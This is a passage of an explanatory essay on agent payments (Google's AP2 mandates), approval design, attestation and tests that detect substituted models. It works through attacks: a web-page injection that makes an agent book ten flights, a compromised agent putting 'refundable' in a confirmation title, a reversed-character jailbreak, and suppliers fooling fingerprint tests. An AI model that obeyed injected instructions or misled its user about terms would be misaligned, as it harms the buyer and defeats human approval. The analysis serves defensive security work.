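The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, records both kinds of approval in signed documents called mandates. More than 60 firms, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, supported the launch, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. But AP2 had no widely adopted reference implementation in early 2026, according to *SoK*, a survey of security in agent commerce by Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026). The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, now hosts work to standardise AP2 further.

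The launch version of AP2 had separate mandates for the user's intent, the cart and the payment. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* has two types. The Checkout Mandate covers what Maria is buying and goes to the airline. The Payment Mandate covers the money and goes to the firms that handle it, including her "credential provider", which supplies the card details and may be a digital wallet. Each type can be open, setting conditions for a future purchase, or closed, referring to one finished booking.

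| Mandate | Contents | Who signs it |
|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout Mandate | The items and sellers that Maria would accept, and the agent's public key | Maria, or Northbridge in her place |
| Open Payment Mandate | Limits on the amount, payee and card, and the agent's public key | Maria, or Northbridge in her place |
| Closed Checkout Mandate | The airline's signed booking and a digest of it | Maria (or Northbridge in her place) if she is present, the agent if she is not |
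| Closed Payment Mandate | The exact amount, payee and card, and the same digest | Maria (or Northbridge in her place) if she is present, the agent if she is not |

If Maria is present, the purchase goes as follows:

1. The agent picks a flight, and the airline returns a signed description of the booking, called the checkout.
2. The agent drafts the two closed mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code without a language model.
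3. The screen shows Maria the contents. She confirms, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the software behind the screen signs both mandates.
4. The agent gives the Payment Mandate to her wallet, which checks it and issues a payment token.
5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the airline. The airline compares the mandate with the booking it is holding and starts the payment.
6. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this booking. The airline and the processor then return signed receipts.

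If Maria won't be there, she signs the open mandates beforehand. They contain the agent's public key, so using them requires proof of possession. When the agent finds a suitable fare, it signs the closed mandates itself and includes a digest of the open ones. The airline and the wallet check the purchase against Maria's conditions, and must refuse it if they don't understand one of them. If the airline can't tell whether the booking meets the conditions, it can return an error, which brings Maria back to approve the final version.

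The table includes "or Northbridge in her place" because AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes two arrangements for signing a mandate. In one, an issuer that the airline already accepts has given Maria a digital credential, and the trusted surface signs with the credential's key. In the other, Northbridge shows Maria its own confirmation screen and then signs with its own key, so the airline has only Northbridge's word that she pressed the button. Northbridge must keep that key out of the agent's reach, but the airline can't see whether it does. Both arrangements produce a valid mandate, and the sample open mandates in the documentation bear a key named "agent-provider-key-1". An airline should check whose key signed the mandate before recording "Maria approved".

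### Changing €385 to €395

A signature on the words "I approve" would be worthless, because anyone could attach it to another purchase. In AP2, the approval contains a digest of the booking. For Maria's flight, the main fields of the closed Payment Mandate might look like this:

```
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.1",
  "transaction_id": "q7Xc...",
  "payee": { "id": "airline-1", "name": "Example Airline" },
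  "payment_amount": { "amount": 38500, "currency": "EUR" },
  "payment_instrument": { "id": "card-1", "type": "card" }
}
```

The amount is in cents. The value of "transaction_id" is the digest of the checkout, including the airline's signature on it. The closed Checkout Mandate contains the same digest in a field called "checkout_hash". Suppose that the price becomes €395 after Maria has approved €385. The agent could try to complete the purchase in several ways:

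- It edits the price in the airline's checkout. The airline's signature no longer matches the text, and the digest changes too.
- It asks the airline for a new checkout at €395. The airline's signature is now valid, but the new checkout has a different digest from the one in Maria's mandates.
- It copies the new digest into her mandates. Her signature on them then fails.
- It leaves the checkout alone and changes 38500 to 39500 in the Payment Mandate. Her signature fails here as well.

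The agent has to go back to Maria. If she had signed open mandates with a €400 limit instead, the agent could sign new closed mandates for €395, and every check would succeed. The protocol is meant to work this way, but an airline that told Maria "you approved €395" would be wrong.

The digest covers only what the airline put in the checkout. The shopping protocol used with AP2, such as the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), determines what the checkout contains. Under UCP, the Checkout Mandate must contain the whole checkout with the airline's authorisation, so the signature on the mandate also covers the airline's signature. But if the checkout only links to the refund conditions, the airline can rewrite that page later without changing the digest.

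Using two mandates also hides Maria's choice of flight from her wallet, which receives the amount, the payee and the digest. AP2 requires the checkout to include some randomness that the wallet can't predict, normally from the airline's signature. This prevents the wallet from working out the flight by computing a digest for every likely booking and comparing the results. If Maria later disputes the charge, the matching digests show that the two mandates belong to the same purchase.

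A limit signed in advance can be misread if its units are unclear. AP2 defines the maximum for a single payment as a whole number of cents, yet one of its examples gives 100.50. Its example of a limit on total spending is 1000.00, apparently in dollars. If Maria's wallet wrote €400 as 40000 and another firm read that number as euros, her limit would be a hundred times too high.

### A checklist for approvals

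Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández propose that an agent should prove, for each request, that the request satisfies the rules that apply to it. They use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. An agent could prove that a fare is within Maria's limit without telling the airline what the limit is, and so without inviting it to charge her exactly €400. In their model, a proof has to establish four things together:

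R = BindPrincipal ∧ BindRequest ∧ BindContext ∧ SatisfyPolicy

"Principal" here means the agent, not the person behind it. BindPrincipal prevents another agent from using the proof, and BindRequest prevents anyone from attaching it to another purchase. BindContext ties the proof to the circumstances of the agent's request, such as the session or the level of risk. SatisfyPolicy means the request meets the rule, and the proof must also identify the version of the rule it used.

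To resist replay, the recipient again has to check the time and remember nonces. The proof must cover the nonce, since otherwise a thief could attach a new nonce to an old proof.

These properties make a useful checklist for AP2, and for the authors' own prototype.

| Property | Attack it should stop | AP2, version 0.2 | The prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal binding | Another agent uses the approval | An open mandate names the agent's key | The agent proves that it knows the secret behind its identifier |
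| Request binding | Someone substitutes another purchase | Both closed mandates contain the digest of the checkout | The proof covers a digest of the agent's plan |
| Policy binding | Someone applies a different rule | A closed mandate contains a digest of the open one, which sets the limits | The proof uses one built-in rule and doesn't name its version |
| Replay resistance | Someone uses the approval again | The agent must wait for a rejection before it tries again, and payment firms may refuse duplicates | A gateway outside the proof remembers used nonces |

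The prototype does not implement context binding. It also can't show that the software acting on a proof carries out the same request. If a gateway checks a proof for the €385 flight and then passes the order to a separate booking program, the proof doesn't constrain what that program buys. No independent cryptographer has audited the circuit (the set of equations that encodes the rule). The authors have not tested a chain of several agents, and their security arguments are informal sketches.

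The proof seems fast enough for a purchase like Maria's. Over 20 runs on a desktop computer, creating a proof took about 352 milliseconds and checking it took about 309, including the time to start the program. A more complicated rule would take longer to prove.

The model has no separate term for a person's approval. A rule could require approval, but the proof would depend on outside evidence that Maria had approved, which is the claim the airline wanted to check. AP2 is more useful here because it defines a step in which a person sees and confirms the purchase.

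According to *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol authenticates agents to merchants. On the checklist, this is principal binding, which doesn't establish that Maria approved the fare. An airline considering Mastercard's Verifiable Intent should ask whose key signs the approval, whether the signature covers the final price, and who records that the agent has used the approval.

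### One mandate, ten airlines

Suppose Maria signs open mandates for a flight of up to €400 and goes to bed. A fault in Northbridge's software, or a malicious instruction that the agent read on a web page, makes the agent book with ten airlines at once. Each airline offers a €400 ticket and receives a correctly signed closed mandate for it. Each airline checks the purchase against Maria's conditions, and her wallet checks each €400 payment against the €400 limit. Every check passes, and Maria is billed €4,000 in total.

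No airline could have noticed this by itself, because each saw its own nonce and booking for the first time and could not see the other nine. As with the bank's macaroon, a limit on each payment caps total spending only if someone keeps a running total.

AP2 puts the main duty on the agent, which must not present a mandate again until it has a receipt rejecting the previous attempt. Software other than the language model must enforce this rule, and the model must not be able to tamper with the receipts. But the duty still falls on Northbridge's side, so the rule may fail if Northbridge is dishonest or runs two copies of the agent that don't share their records. Wallets, card networks and payment processors "may" reject overlapping mandates, which would protect Maria from Northbridge, but AP2 doesn't require them to, which is odd because the protocol otherwise treats every agent as a potential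 attacker.

In February 2026, Lan and colleagues made a similar criticism, apparently of the earlier version, in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*. They found that AP2 did not require recipients to invalidate a mandate after one purchase, or to check at the moment of payment that the mandate was for this merchant, which matters when one processor serves many merchants. Version 0.2 addresses much of the second problem on paper, because a closed Payment Mandate must name the payee and the processor must check that the payment belongs to the booking. The first problem remains wherever payment firms choose not to keep a record of used mandates.

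Keeping a record isn't quite enough either, because two requests can arrive together. Suppose that Maria has set a total of €400 and her wallet works like this:

```
request A reads the balance:  400 left
request B reads the balance:  400 left
request A:  385 ≤ 400, so pay
request B:  385 ≤ 400, so pay
```

The wallet has paid €770 even though its record is accurate. To prevent this, it has to check the balance and set the money aside in one indivisible step. It then reserves €385 for request A and refuses request B because only €15 is left. If the airline can't complete the first booking, the wallet releases the reserved money.

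Blackburn and colleagues build this kind of reservation into a protocol for ChainIT, the company where they are executives. In their example, an agent has $5,000 left of its monthly limit when two requests for $4,000 arrive at the same time. The ledger processes them one at a time, so the first succeeds and the second fails. The company is promoting this design and the example doesn't test it, but the reasoning holds for any payment system.

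AP2 has a condition for total spending, intended for mandates that an agent may use repeatedly. Whoever checks it must add up the earlier payments, but a wallet or bank can only count the ones it sees. If Maria's mandate allows two cards from different banks, each bank may see €400 of unused budget, and AP2 doesn't describe how they would share a total. Maria can avoid this problem by allowing only one card, and she can prevent the ten bookings by naming a single airline. Both restrictions make the agent less useful if she wants the cheapest fare from anyone.

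Honest agents can also buy something twice. Suppose the airline issues the ticket but its receipt gets lost on the way back. Under AP2's rule, the agent can't reuse the mandate without a rejection, so it has to stop without knowing whether Maria has a seat. An agent that ignores the rule and retries may buy a second ticket. Blackburn and colleagues avoid this by having a retry return the result of the first attempt instead of starting another payment. The airline could do the same if it recognised the digest of a booking it had already completed.

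### A summary that the agent wrote

The digest proves that the booking is the one in the mandate. Maria may still have had a different booking in mind when she pressed the button, because she relied on what the screen showed her, and the agent prepares that information.

This is an old problem with digital signatures, known as "what you see is what you sign". Blackburn and colleagues note that European payment rules partly address it by requiring the customer's authentication code to be linked to the specific amount and payee. With that link, nobody can change Maria's €385 payment to the airline to €395 or send it to someone else. But the agent could still have misled her about other terms, such as whether the ticket was refundable.

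AP2's defence is the trusted surface, which must not use a language model. But ordinary code can still display a false description supplied by the agent. In AP2's sample request, the agent sends the surface one object that sets out the confirmation screen, with the merchant's name, the amount and a table of items, and another that contains the mandates. If the purchase were a flight, a compromised agent could put "refundable ticket" in the first object and a non-refundable booking in the second. The second object includes the checkout that the airline signed, so the surface could catch this, but only if it compares the two objects or builds the screen from the airline's text.

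Comparison is harder for purchases that Maria approves in advance, since no airline has signed anything yet. In an open Checkout Mandate, each acceptable item has an identifier and a title. Maria reads the title. When the airline later checks the purchase, it matches only the identifier. The agent could therefore write:

```
{ "id": "LIS-BASIC-07", "title": "Lisbon, refundable" }
```

If "LIS-BASIC-07" is the airline's code for its cheapest non-refundable ticket, the airline will find that the booking matches the mandate exactly. The trusted surface could detect the false title only by looking up the code with the airline before showing Maria the screen. The €400 limit still caps her loss, but she may pay for a ticket she would have refused.

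A language model can cause the same result without malice by misreading a fare table and filling in the wrong title. When Maria approves a purchase in advance, AP2 requires the agent to repeat back its interpretation of what she wants. This catches misunderstandings that show up in the wording, but it can't catch an error in the code behind the words.

When Maria is present, the simplest solution is for the agent to find the flight and for her to confirm it on a page that the airline controls. According to AP2, ordinary online shopping security is sufficient when a trusted surface deals directly with a merchant's conventional software, and such a purchase can often replace the mandate procedure. The airline also gets better evidence, because it knows what it displayed. In a dispute over a mandate, the signed records show what the mandate contained. AP2 treats them as evidence of what the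 user saw, but this is correct only if the trusted surface showed her the same thing.

### The fortieth approval of the day

Maria could sign nothing in advance and have her agent get her approval every time. She then has to give a fingerprint on her phone before the agent renews a parking permit, orders printer paper, pays for an article or changes a dinner reservation. By evening she has approved 39 requests, all for things she wanted. The fortieth looks like the others but is for a flight on the wrong date, and she approves it while talking to someone else.

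Maria's signature is identical to one she would have made after reading every line. The fingerprint shows that she was there, and the digest shows which booking the software signed for, but the airline can't tell from either whether she was paying attention. Blackburn and colleagues list a related case among the risks their system doesn't remove, in which someone with full authority approves a payment after being deceived about its purpose or recipient.

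They argue that confirming every transaction would make delegation pointless, and reserve human approval for requests that cross a boundary, such as a new payee, a higher amount or an irreversible payment. *AESP* (Wang, 2026), a payment protocol that keeps agents within limits set by a person, takes a similar approach. It runs eight automatic checks on the amount, time, recipient and remaining budget, among other things. Requests that fail any check go to the person's phone, and the rest go ahead. Major changes to the rules, such as a higher spending limit, need biometric confirmation, such as a fingerprint.

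Wang's target is for the checks to automatically block at least 90% of unauthorised transactions while blocking or referring to the person no more than 5% of legitimate ones. Both figures are hypotheses with a plan for testing them, and Wang doesn't show that the design achieves either. If Maria's agent makes 800 legitimate requests a day, the system can meet the 5% target and still send her 40 prompts. Wang sensibly counts the number of reviews as a separate burden and gives the system no security credit for them. Otherwise, a design could score well by referring every suspicious request to a tired person.

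To get fewer prompts, Maria has to set wider limits, and the agent then buys more things that she never sees. This is probably worthwhile for a parking permit, because the amount is small and the price hardly varies. Flights differ more in ways that a spending limit doesn't capture, such as the date, the airport and the refund conditions. Maria might reasonably let the agent renew the permit without asking her, but insist on seeing the flight before the agent books it.

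The Payment Mandate in AP2 has an optional field for risk signals that the trusted surface collects when it creates the mandate. AP2 doesn't specify which signals, so a surface could use the field to report how many approvals Maria had given that day and how long the screen was open before she confirmed. Her bank might then question a purchase that she approved in half a second. The bank would be relying on whoever runs the screen to report this honestly, which would be Northbridge if it signs in Maria's place.

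## Which software is running

The agent's last sentence, "I run model M with its safeguards on", describes a machine that the airline can't see. Maria can't vouch for it either, because she knows no more about Northbridge's servers than the airline does. The sentence is also ambiguous, since "model M" could refer to any of the following:

| Meaning | In Northbridge's case | How it might change overnight |
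|---|---|---|
| The weights | The billions of numbers that M's developer set by training | Northbridge's supplier switches to a cheaper model |
| The configuration | The system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads first) and the tools it can use | An engineer deletes the rule about non-refundable tickets |
| The running process | The program now active on a particular server | Somebody starts a different program there |
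| The behaviour | What the agent does with today's request | The agent meets a fare page unlike any in its tests |

The safeguards can be in several parts of the system. M's developer may have trained refusals of certain requests into the weights, Northbridge may have written a rule into the system prompt, and a separate program may filter the model's output. Evidence that one of these safeguards is in place doesn't show that the others are.

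### A certificate for the process

Large companies run thousands of short-lived programs that have to recognise one another. SPIFFE is a standard for naming such programs, and SPIRE is the software that usually issues their certificates. This is workload identity, and Otsuka and colleagues call it the most mature option for authenticating agents. For Northbridge's booking agent, it would work as follows:

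1. An administrator registers a name, such as spiffe://northbridge.example/booking-agent, and the properties that a program must have to use it.
2. The booking program asks the SPIRE software on its server for an identity.
3. SPIRE examines the program. It can check the user account that the program runs under, its account in Kubernetes (a system that manages many programs across many servers), the digest of its container image (the package of code from which it started), and details of the cloud machine.
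4. If these match the registered properties, SPIRE issues a short-lived certificate or token with the name in it.

A rogue program on the same server can't get the booking agent's certificate just by requesting it, because it lacks the required properties. The payments company Block uses this system in production.

None of the properties describes the model. The image digest comes closest, but it covers only what is in the package, and many agents contain no model. Northbridge's program might send text to a supplier's API and act on the reply. If the supplier replaces M with a cheaper model, the program, its digest and its certificate stay the same. Ramil and colleagues observe that SPIFFE identifies the node or container, not the weights or the behaviour. The airline also has to consider that the certificate is still Northbridge's statement about its own machines, since Northbridge chose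 the properties and operates SPIRE.

### A signature from the chip

Remote attestation gives the airline a witness other than Northbridge. It relies on a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor that keeps a program and its memory isolated from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and whoever administers it. Suppose that Northbridge runs both the agent and model M inside one:

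1. As the software loads, the hardware computes a digest of it, called the measurement. The software that loads first can then measure what it loads next, such as the weights and the system prompt.
2. The airline sends a nonce.
3. The agent generates a new key pair inside the isolated area.
4. The hardware signs a report containing the measurement, the nonce and the new public key. It uses a private key that stays in the chip, and the chip maker's certificate shows that the key belongs to genuine hardware.
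5. The airline checks the signature and the nonce, and compares the measurement with the value it expects for model M in the approved configuration.
6. The agent signs the booking with its new private key.

Without the last step, Northbridge could keep one impeccable machine for answering attestation requests and book flights from another.

A measurement is a meaningless string until the airline has something to compare it with. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, write that attestation needs open-source components and a way to distribute or verify the hashes of models. For Northbridge's agent, somebody would have to publish:

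- the source code of the program that runs the model, with build instructions that give everyone the same digest;
- the digest of M's weights, which M's developer can release without releasing the weights;
- the digest of the system prompt and the list of tools, with the text itself or an auditor's account of it.

If Northbridge keeps its prompt secret, the airline can check only that the prompt is the one the auditor read. It has to trust the auditor's claim that the prompt contains the safeguards.

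Cai and colleagues say that attestation replaces trust in the provider's honesty with trust in the hardware manufacturer's integrity. The airline relies on the chip maker to protect the signing keys and to have built an area that is properly isolated. It also relies on whoever built the software, because a correctly measured program may still contain a bug, or a feature that fetches new instructions after the measurement. The host, the company that owns the machine, can't alter the isolated program through ordinary software, but it has physical access to the machine. Researchers have shown that physical attacks can defeat such hardware, and chip makers have generally replied that they don't promise to prevent attacks that require physical access.

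The speed penalty is modest. Cai and colleagues ran a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on an Nvidia H100, with and without the protection. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protected system produced 943 tokens (word fragments) a second instead of 971, a loss of about 3%. With a single request, the loss was about 15%.

If M runs at a supplier, the supplier has to attest the weights, in addition to Northbridge attesting its own program. Northbridge's program has to check the supplier's attestation before it sends any text. The airline can then read the program's published code to confirm that it makes this check. Getting every company in the chain to take part is difficult, and Cai and colleagues name adoption by providers as the main barrier.

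### Testing the model from outside

Where the supplier offers no attestation, a customer can try to identify the model from its answers, most simply by asking it what it is. Cai and colleagues asked Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models this question after adding a one-line system prompt that identified them as Llama, made by Meta. The models then identified themselves correctly much less often, although a few contradicted the prompt. Even without such a prompt, they could usually identify only their family and developer. They correctly answered questions about their size or numerical precision less than 5% of the time.

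Statistical tests do better, but they have trouble detecting quantisation, a common way to save money by storing the weights at lower precision. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to tell quantised models from the originals and got about 50% accuracy, the same as guessing. They also tried model equality testing, which compares a batch of answers with a batch from the genuine model. It did no better than chance when only a fifth of the answers came from a quantised copy. Comparing the probabilities the model assigns to each token is more sensitive, but many suppliers don't release them. A dishonest supplier can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

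Some unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, known as "shadow APIs", seem to substitute other models for the ones they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models at each of three resellers with LLMmap, which sends chosen questions and matches the answers to stored fingerprints of known models. Eleven of the 24 services failed the test. At two of the resellers, "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues caution that a match supports an identification but doesn't prove it. These resellers are also not typical suppliers.

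A supplier's model can pass the fingerprint test and still perform much worse than the original service. In the same study, all three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right fingerprint but scored about 37% on a medical exam on which Google's own service scored 84%. The study did not establish why.

Later tests try to detect suppliers that substitute a different model only some of the time. IRIS (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026, *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*) prompts the model for random digits or strings. Language models are bad at producing random output, and their biases, such as favouring certain digits, differ from model to model. IRIS measures these biases using a trusted source of the model, then counts the supplier's answers that don't fit them.

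*API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) uses ordinary questions. The tester runs the claimed model locally and calculates how surprising each returned answer would be if that model had written it:

z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²

Here s is the surprise at each token (the negative logarithm of its probability), H is the average surprise under the model's probabilities, and σ² is the variance. Honest suppliers use different temperature settings, which make word choice more or less random, so the test first finds the temperature that best centres the scores of the whole batch. It then counts the answers that score above 3 and flags the supplier if there are more than an honest supplier's settings would explain.

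| Test | What the tester needs | Substitution detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | Fingerprints of known models | 95% of trials with complete substitution | 3% |
| Model equality testing | Answers from the genuine model | 81% of the same kind of trial | 4.7% |
| IRIS | A trusted source of the claimed model | 85% on average when 30% of answers are substitutes, for 218 of 272 model pairs | 1.7% |
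| API-TAIL, 200 questions | The weights of the claimed model | At least 69% when 10% of answers are substitutes, in 13 of 16 settings | At most 6.9% at any of 26 honest services |

The first two rows come from a check by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues on six services whose real models they knew. The rates aren't directly comparable, because each study staged different substitutions.

The averages also hide some bad failures. IRIS's 85% excludes 54 pairs that were too similar to separate reliably, many of them closely related models. In one setting, API-TAIL caught none of the cases in which 10% of the answers came from a substitute model, and only 7% of those in which 25% did. The substitute was the previous release of the same model, the kind of replacement a supplier might choose. If a model's weights are secret, only its developer can run API-TAIL on it. Zhang, Zhang and Qin also cite research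 in which a weaker model learned to imitate another model's fingerprint.

An alarm doesn't prove dishonesty either. IRIS distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of companies offering the same open model, because they used different precision or different low-level software. A customer may want to know about such differences, but the companies might all be serving the model they named.

Suppliers willing to cooperate could make testing easier. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose that an auditor assign each model a secret set of words, which the model uses slightly more often in the summary of its reasoning. The auditor counts these words to check the model's identity. Because the model favors these words only in the summary, the answer is almost unaffected, but a supplier could write the summary with the genuine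 model and the answer with a cheaper one.

All these tests require the tester to send the model many questions. The airline only receives a booking request, so it doesn't have that access. It could ask Northbridge's agent for 80 strings of random digits before selling it a ticket, but a booking agent may reasonably decline, and its system prompt could distort the result. The tests are more useful to Northbridge, which may believe it runs M when its supplier has switched to another model.

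### Proving the computation

A zero-knowledge proof could show that an answer came from particular weights without revealing them or relying on special hardware. The developer publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights as a digest fixes a message. For each answer, whoever runs the model proves that those weights produce this output from this input. In *NanoZK* (2026), which proves each layer of the network separately, the verifier also checks the commitment against the model's announced identity. The airline therefore still needs someone to tell it which commitment belongs to M.

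Producing the proof takes far more computation than running the model. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that a proof for the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model, took about 104 seconds with 16 tokens of text on 32 processor threads. The large version took about 526 seconds. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, needed 388 seconds to prove a run of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and 2.4 seconds to check the proof. The paper's own method takes milliseconds, but it reveals only the values along a path through the network, so one check can miss a change elsewhere. The proof also has to include the weights on that path.

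Newer systems handle larger models. *Sable* (2026) proves runs of a 32-billion-parameter model in roughly 15 to 24 milliseconds per token. That is 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter, 40 to 64 times less than zkLLM takes, partly because of a faster chip. At this rate, a proof would take between two and a half and four minutes if Northbridge's agent processed 10,000 tokens of fare tables and instructions. Sable doesn't yet hide the weights. FlashProve, which does, has proved runs of a still larger model in a similar time per active parameter. Its successor, *FlashProve-Next* (2026), is a design for commercial APIs.

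*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) finds that published systems take about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token to produce a proof. For the two systems with reported times for running the model without a proof, adding one made it between ten and a thousand times slower. Most of these figures come from the systems' own developers. Proofs are now feasible for an occasional high-value decision, but they would be expensive for a travel agent that answers thousands of customers.

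Like a proof that a purchase is within Maria's limit, a proof of M's computation doesn't constrain what Northbridge's program does next.

### What a matching hash predicts

Suppose M's developer tested the model and found that it nearly always asked for confirmation before spending more than €300. The airline gets an attestation in which the hash of the weights matches the published one. The airline can't conclude from the hash alone that Northbridge's agent will also ask.

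The same weights can behave differently under a different system prompt. In the experiment by Cai and colleagues, one added line made models misstate their own name without changing the weights or their hash. The hash would also still match if Northbridge told M to complete purchases without interrupting the customer, or if an engineer had switched off a separate safety filter.

Even with a fixed prompt, an agent's behavior can change with its input. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues sent harmful requests to the genuine Gemini 2.5 Flash model through Google's own service, disguising them by reversing the characters in each sentence. The answers received an average harmfulness score of 0.90, close to the top of the scale. An evaluation that used only plainly worded requests couldn't have measured this weakness. For a booking agent, the unfamiliar input might be an airline page that lists the price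 of each leg separately, so that the agent sees two fares under €300 and doesn't ask. Otsuka and colleagues note that even an identical prompt and input can produce different actions on two occasions, because models usually generate text partly at random.

A mismatched hash is also weak evidence. Quantising a model changes every digest of its weights, yet Cai and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test before quantisation and 77.8% after.

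The airline would have better grounds for its conclusion if both the evaluation and the measurement covered the whole configuration. It could then establish that the agent has the same weights, prompt, tools and filters as the one tested. It would still have to judge whether booking this flight resembles the test tasks, and a low failure rate in the tests would make a failure today unlikely but not impossible.

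Some designs put a hash of the model in the agent's identity record. Ramil and colleagues do this without trusted hardware, so that any machine can take part, and add checks on whether the agent's behaviour over time fits the declared model. But without a measurement of the running software, the hash shows which weights somebody registered, not which ones are running now. Because credentials issued in advance go out of date, Xu and colleagues have the checking agent ask for fresh evidence of the other agent's context and workload. This is better than relying on old evidence, but if the agent's own software writes it, the recipient still has to trust the caller.

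### The container and the content

Otsuka and colleagues argue that every current mechanism authenticates the "container" of an agent's identity, meaning its tokens, certificates, SPIFFE identities and signed Agent Cards. They say none authenticates the "content", which is the model's weights, the system prompt and the intent behind the agent's next action.

This is right about the containers the survey lists. An airline that has checked Northbridge's certificate and its SPIFFE identity still knows nothing about M. Elsewhere, however, the survey states that an agent credential proves which model is running, which contradicts this argument. A credential could prove that only if its issuer had checked a measurement of the model, and issuers of ordinary tokens and certificates make no such check.

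The argument is too broad, because attestation can verify weights and system prompts, two of the three things that Otsuka and colleagues call content. Both are files that a machine can measure. If the builder includes them in the measurement and somebody publishes the expected values, the airline can compare the results with those values. Otsuka and colleagues themselves describe trusted hardware as proving that an agent runs specific, unmodified code.

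A measurement can't verify an agent's intent, because intent isn't a file and nobody can publish an expected value for it. An agent that has picked up a stranger's instructions from a web page still has the same weights and system prompt, so its measurement still matches.

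## Whose word the recipient accepts instead

Each check so far has ended with a statement by someone other than the agent, such as a certification authority, a login provider or a chip maker. The airline can tell from the signature who made the statement. Step 4 of the five-step inference is to believe the statement. Whether the airline should believe it depends on what the issuer checked before signing, whether the issuer could know that the statement was true, and what consequences the issuer would face for a mistake.

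### What issuers check before they sign

| Issuer | What it checks | What it can vouch for | Who usually pays | Who bears the cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification authority (ordinary website certificate) | Control of the domain | The link between a key and a web address | The site's owner, unless the certificate is free | Mostly the recipient |
| Identity-proofing service | Documents, and whether they belong to the person showing them | A person's name, age and similar facts | The business that wants the check | Whoever the contract names |
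| Government wallet | Official records | A person's legal identity | Taxpayers | In the EU, a negligent issuer |
| Legal-entity registry | The company register | Which firm this is, and who its officers are | The firm | Whoever the contract names |
| Agent registry | Often only control of a key or a web address | That somebody registered this agent | The operator or the registry's host | Mostly the recipient |
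| The operator, for its own user | Whatever its sign-up procedure requires | That one of its account holders is behind the request | The user | The recipient, unless it can recover the loss from the operator |

An ordinary website certificate involves the simplest check. The certification authority asks the applicant to place a random value on the website or in the domain's public records, and looks for it there. Software can do this in seconds, and Let's Encrypt, the largest such authority, charges nothing. The certificate shows only that whoever obtained it controlled northbridge.example at the time, because the authority doesn't check which firm is applying.

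An identity-proofing service examines a person's documents and checks that they belong to her, for example by comparing a live picture of her face with her passport photo. NIST defines three levels for such checks, and Proof, a company that sells them, is certified at the middle level, according to Help Net Security's *Proof’s x401 establishes an open protocol for AI agent identity and authorization*. The certification covers Proof's procedure, but if a good forgery gets through, the impostor receives a credential that looks exactly like Maria's.

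Firms can have a Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code that banks and regulators use to tell companies apart. More than 3.4 million entities have one, writes Kech (2026), in *When AI agents transact, who stands behind them?* Kech is chief executive of the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), which runs the system under the oversight of public authorities from more than 50 jurisdictions. The verifiable LEI (vLEI) is a signed version that software can check. GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) describes how a chain of credentials could connect a firm with its agent:

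1. One credential links Northbridge's key to its LEI.
2. Another names an officer, such as the finance director, and her role.
3. The director signs an Agent Mandate Credential for the agent, which sets out what it may do, up to what amount, with whom and until when.

The last credential is only a proposal. Nobody has defined its format, payment firms have no standard interface for checking it, and GLEIF leaves open whether an agent could pass its mandate to a sub-agent. But an officer could already use the other two credentials to sign a statement that northbridge.example belongs to the firm, a link that Web Bot Auth leaves the airline to establish. Those two credentials don't help with Maria, because the LEI system covers organisations. Most of the work on agents is at this early stage. *AGTP Binding to the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI and vLEI)* (Hood, 2026), an individual draft from 30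 October, proposes connecting an agent protocol to the LEI. The vLEI itself has been tested in Project Aperta, a prototype for cross-border finance, according to Biometric Update's *GLEIF, BIS test vLEI as trust layer for cross-border open finance*.

A voluntary agent registry may list anybody who fills in the form. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a much stricter system, in which the law would tie every action by an AI to a human principal, as banking rules tie payments to identified customers. AIs would run companies called "A-corps", which identifiable humans would have to own. An A-corp could make a contract only by presenting its digital certificate, so the recipient would always have an owner to pursue. The system would be only as reliable as its check on owners, because an A-corp's registered owner could be a straw man who lends his name for a fee, as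 already happens in company registers.

An operator can also vouch for its own user, for example by signing "our customer Maria sent this, and we have seen her passport". Northbridge may know more about Maria than any outside issuer, but it earns money from her bookings and is part of the caller. GLEIF discusses a similar arrangement in which the company that runs an agent signs statements about the agent's software. GLEIF considers this the most realistic short-term option and argues that the company should be responsible for the statements because it benefits from the agent's actions. This assigns blame reasonably, but it gives the airline no independent evidence.

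The airline often pays nothing for the statements it relies on. The website owner chooses the certification authority and the firm chooses its LEI issuer, so issuers competing for these customers have a reason to keep their checks cheap and quick. The airline would suffer from a mistake but may have no contract with the issuer. Even for "extended validation" certificates, which require a check on the company, industry rules let an authority cap its liability at $2,000 per recipient and certificate. EU law is stricter, making trust service providers liable for damage they cause through negligence. It presumes that the most closely supervised providers were negligent unless they prove otherwise.

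### Standing to make a claim

Maria's bank knows that she has an account, that she passed its identity check when she opened the account, and whether she can pay €385. It doesn't know whether Northbridge's agent read the fare table correctly or whether the agent's safeguards are on, so a statement from the bank about the agent's conduct would be no more credible to the airline than one from a stranger.

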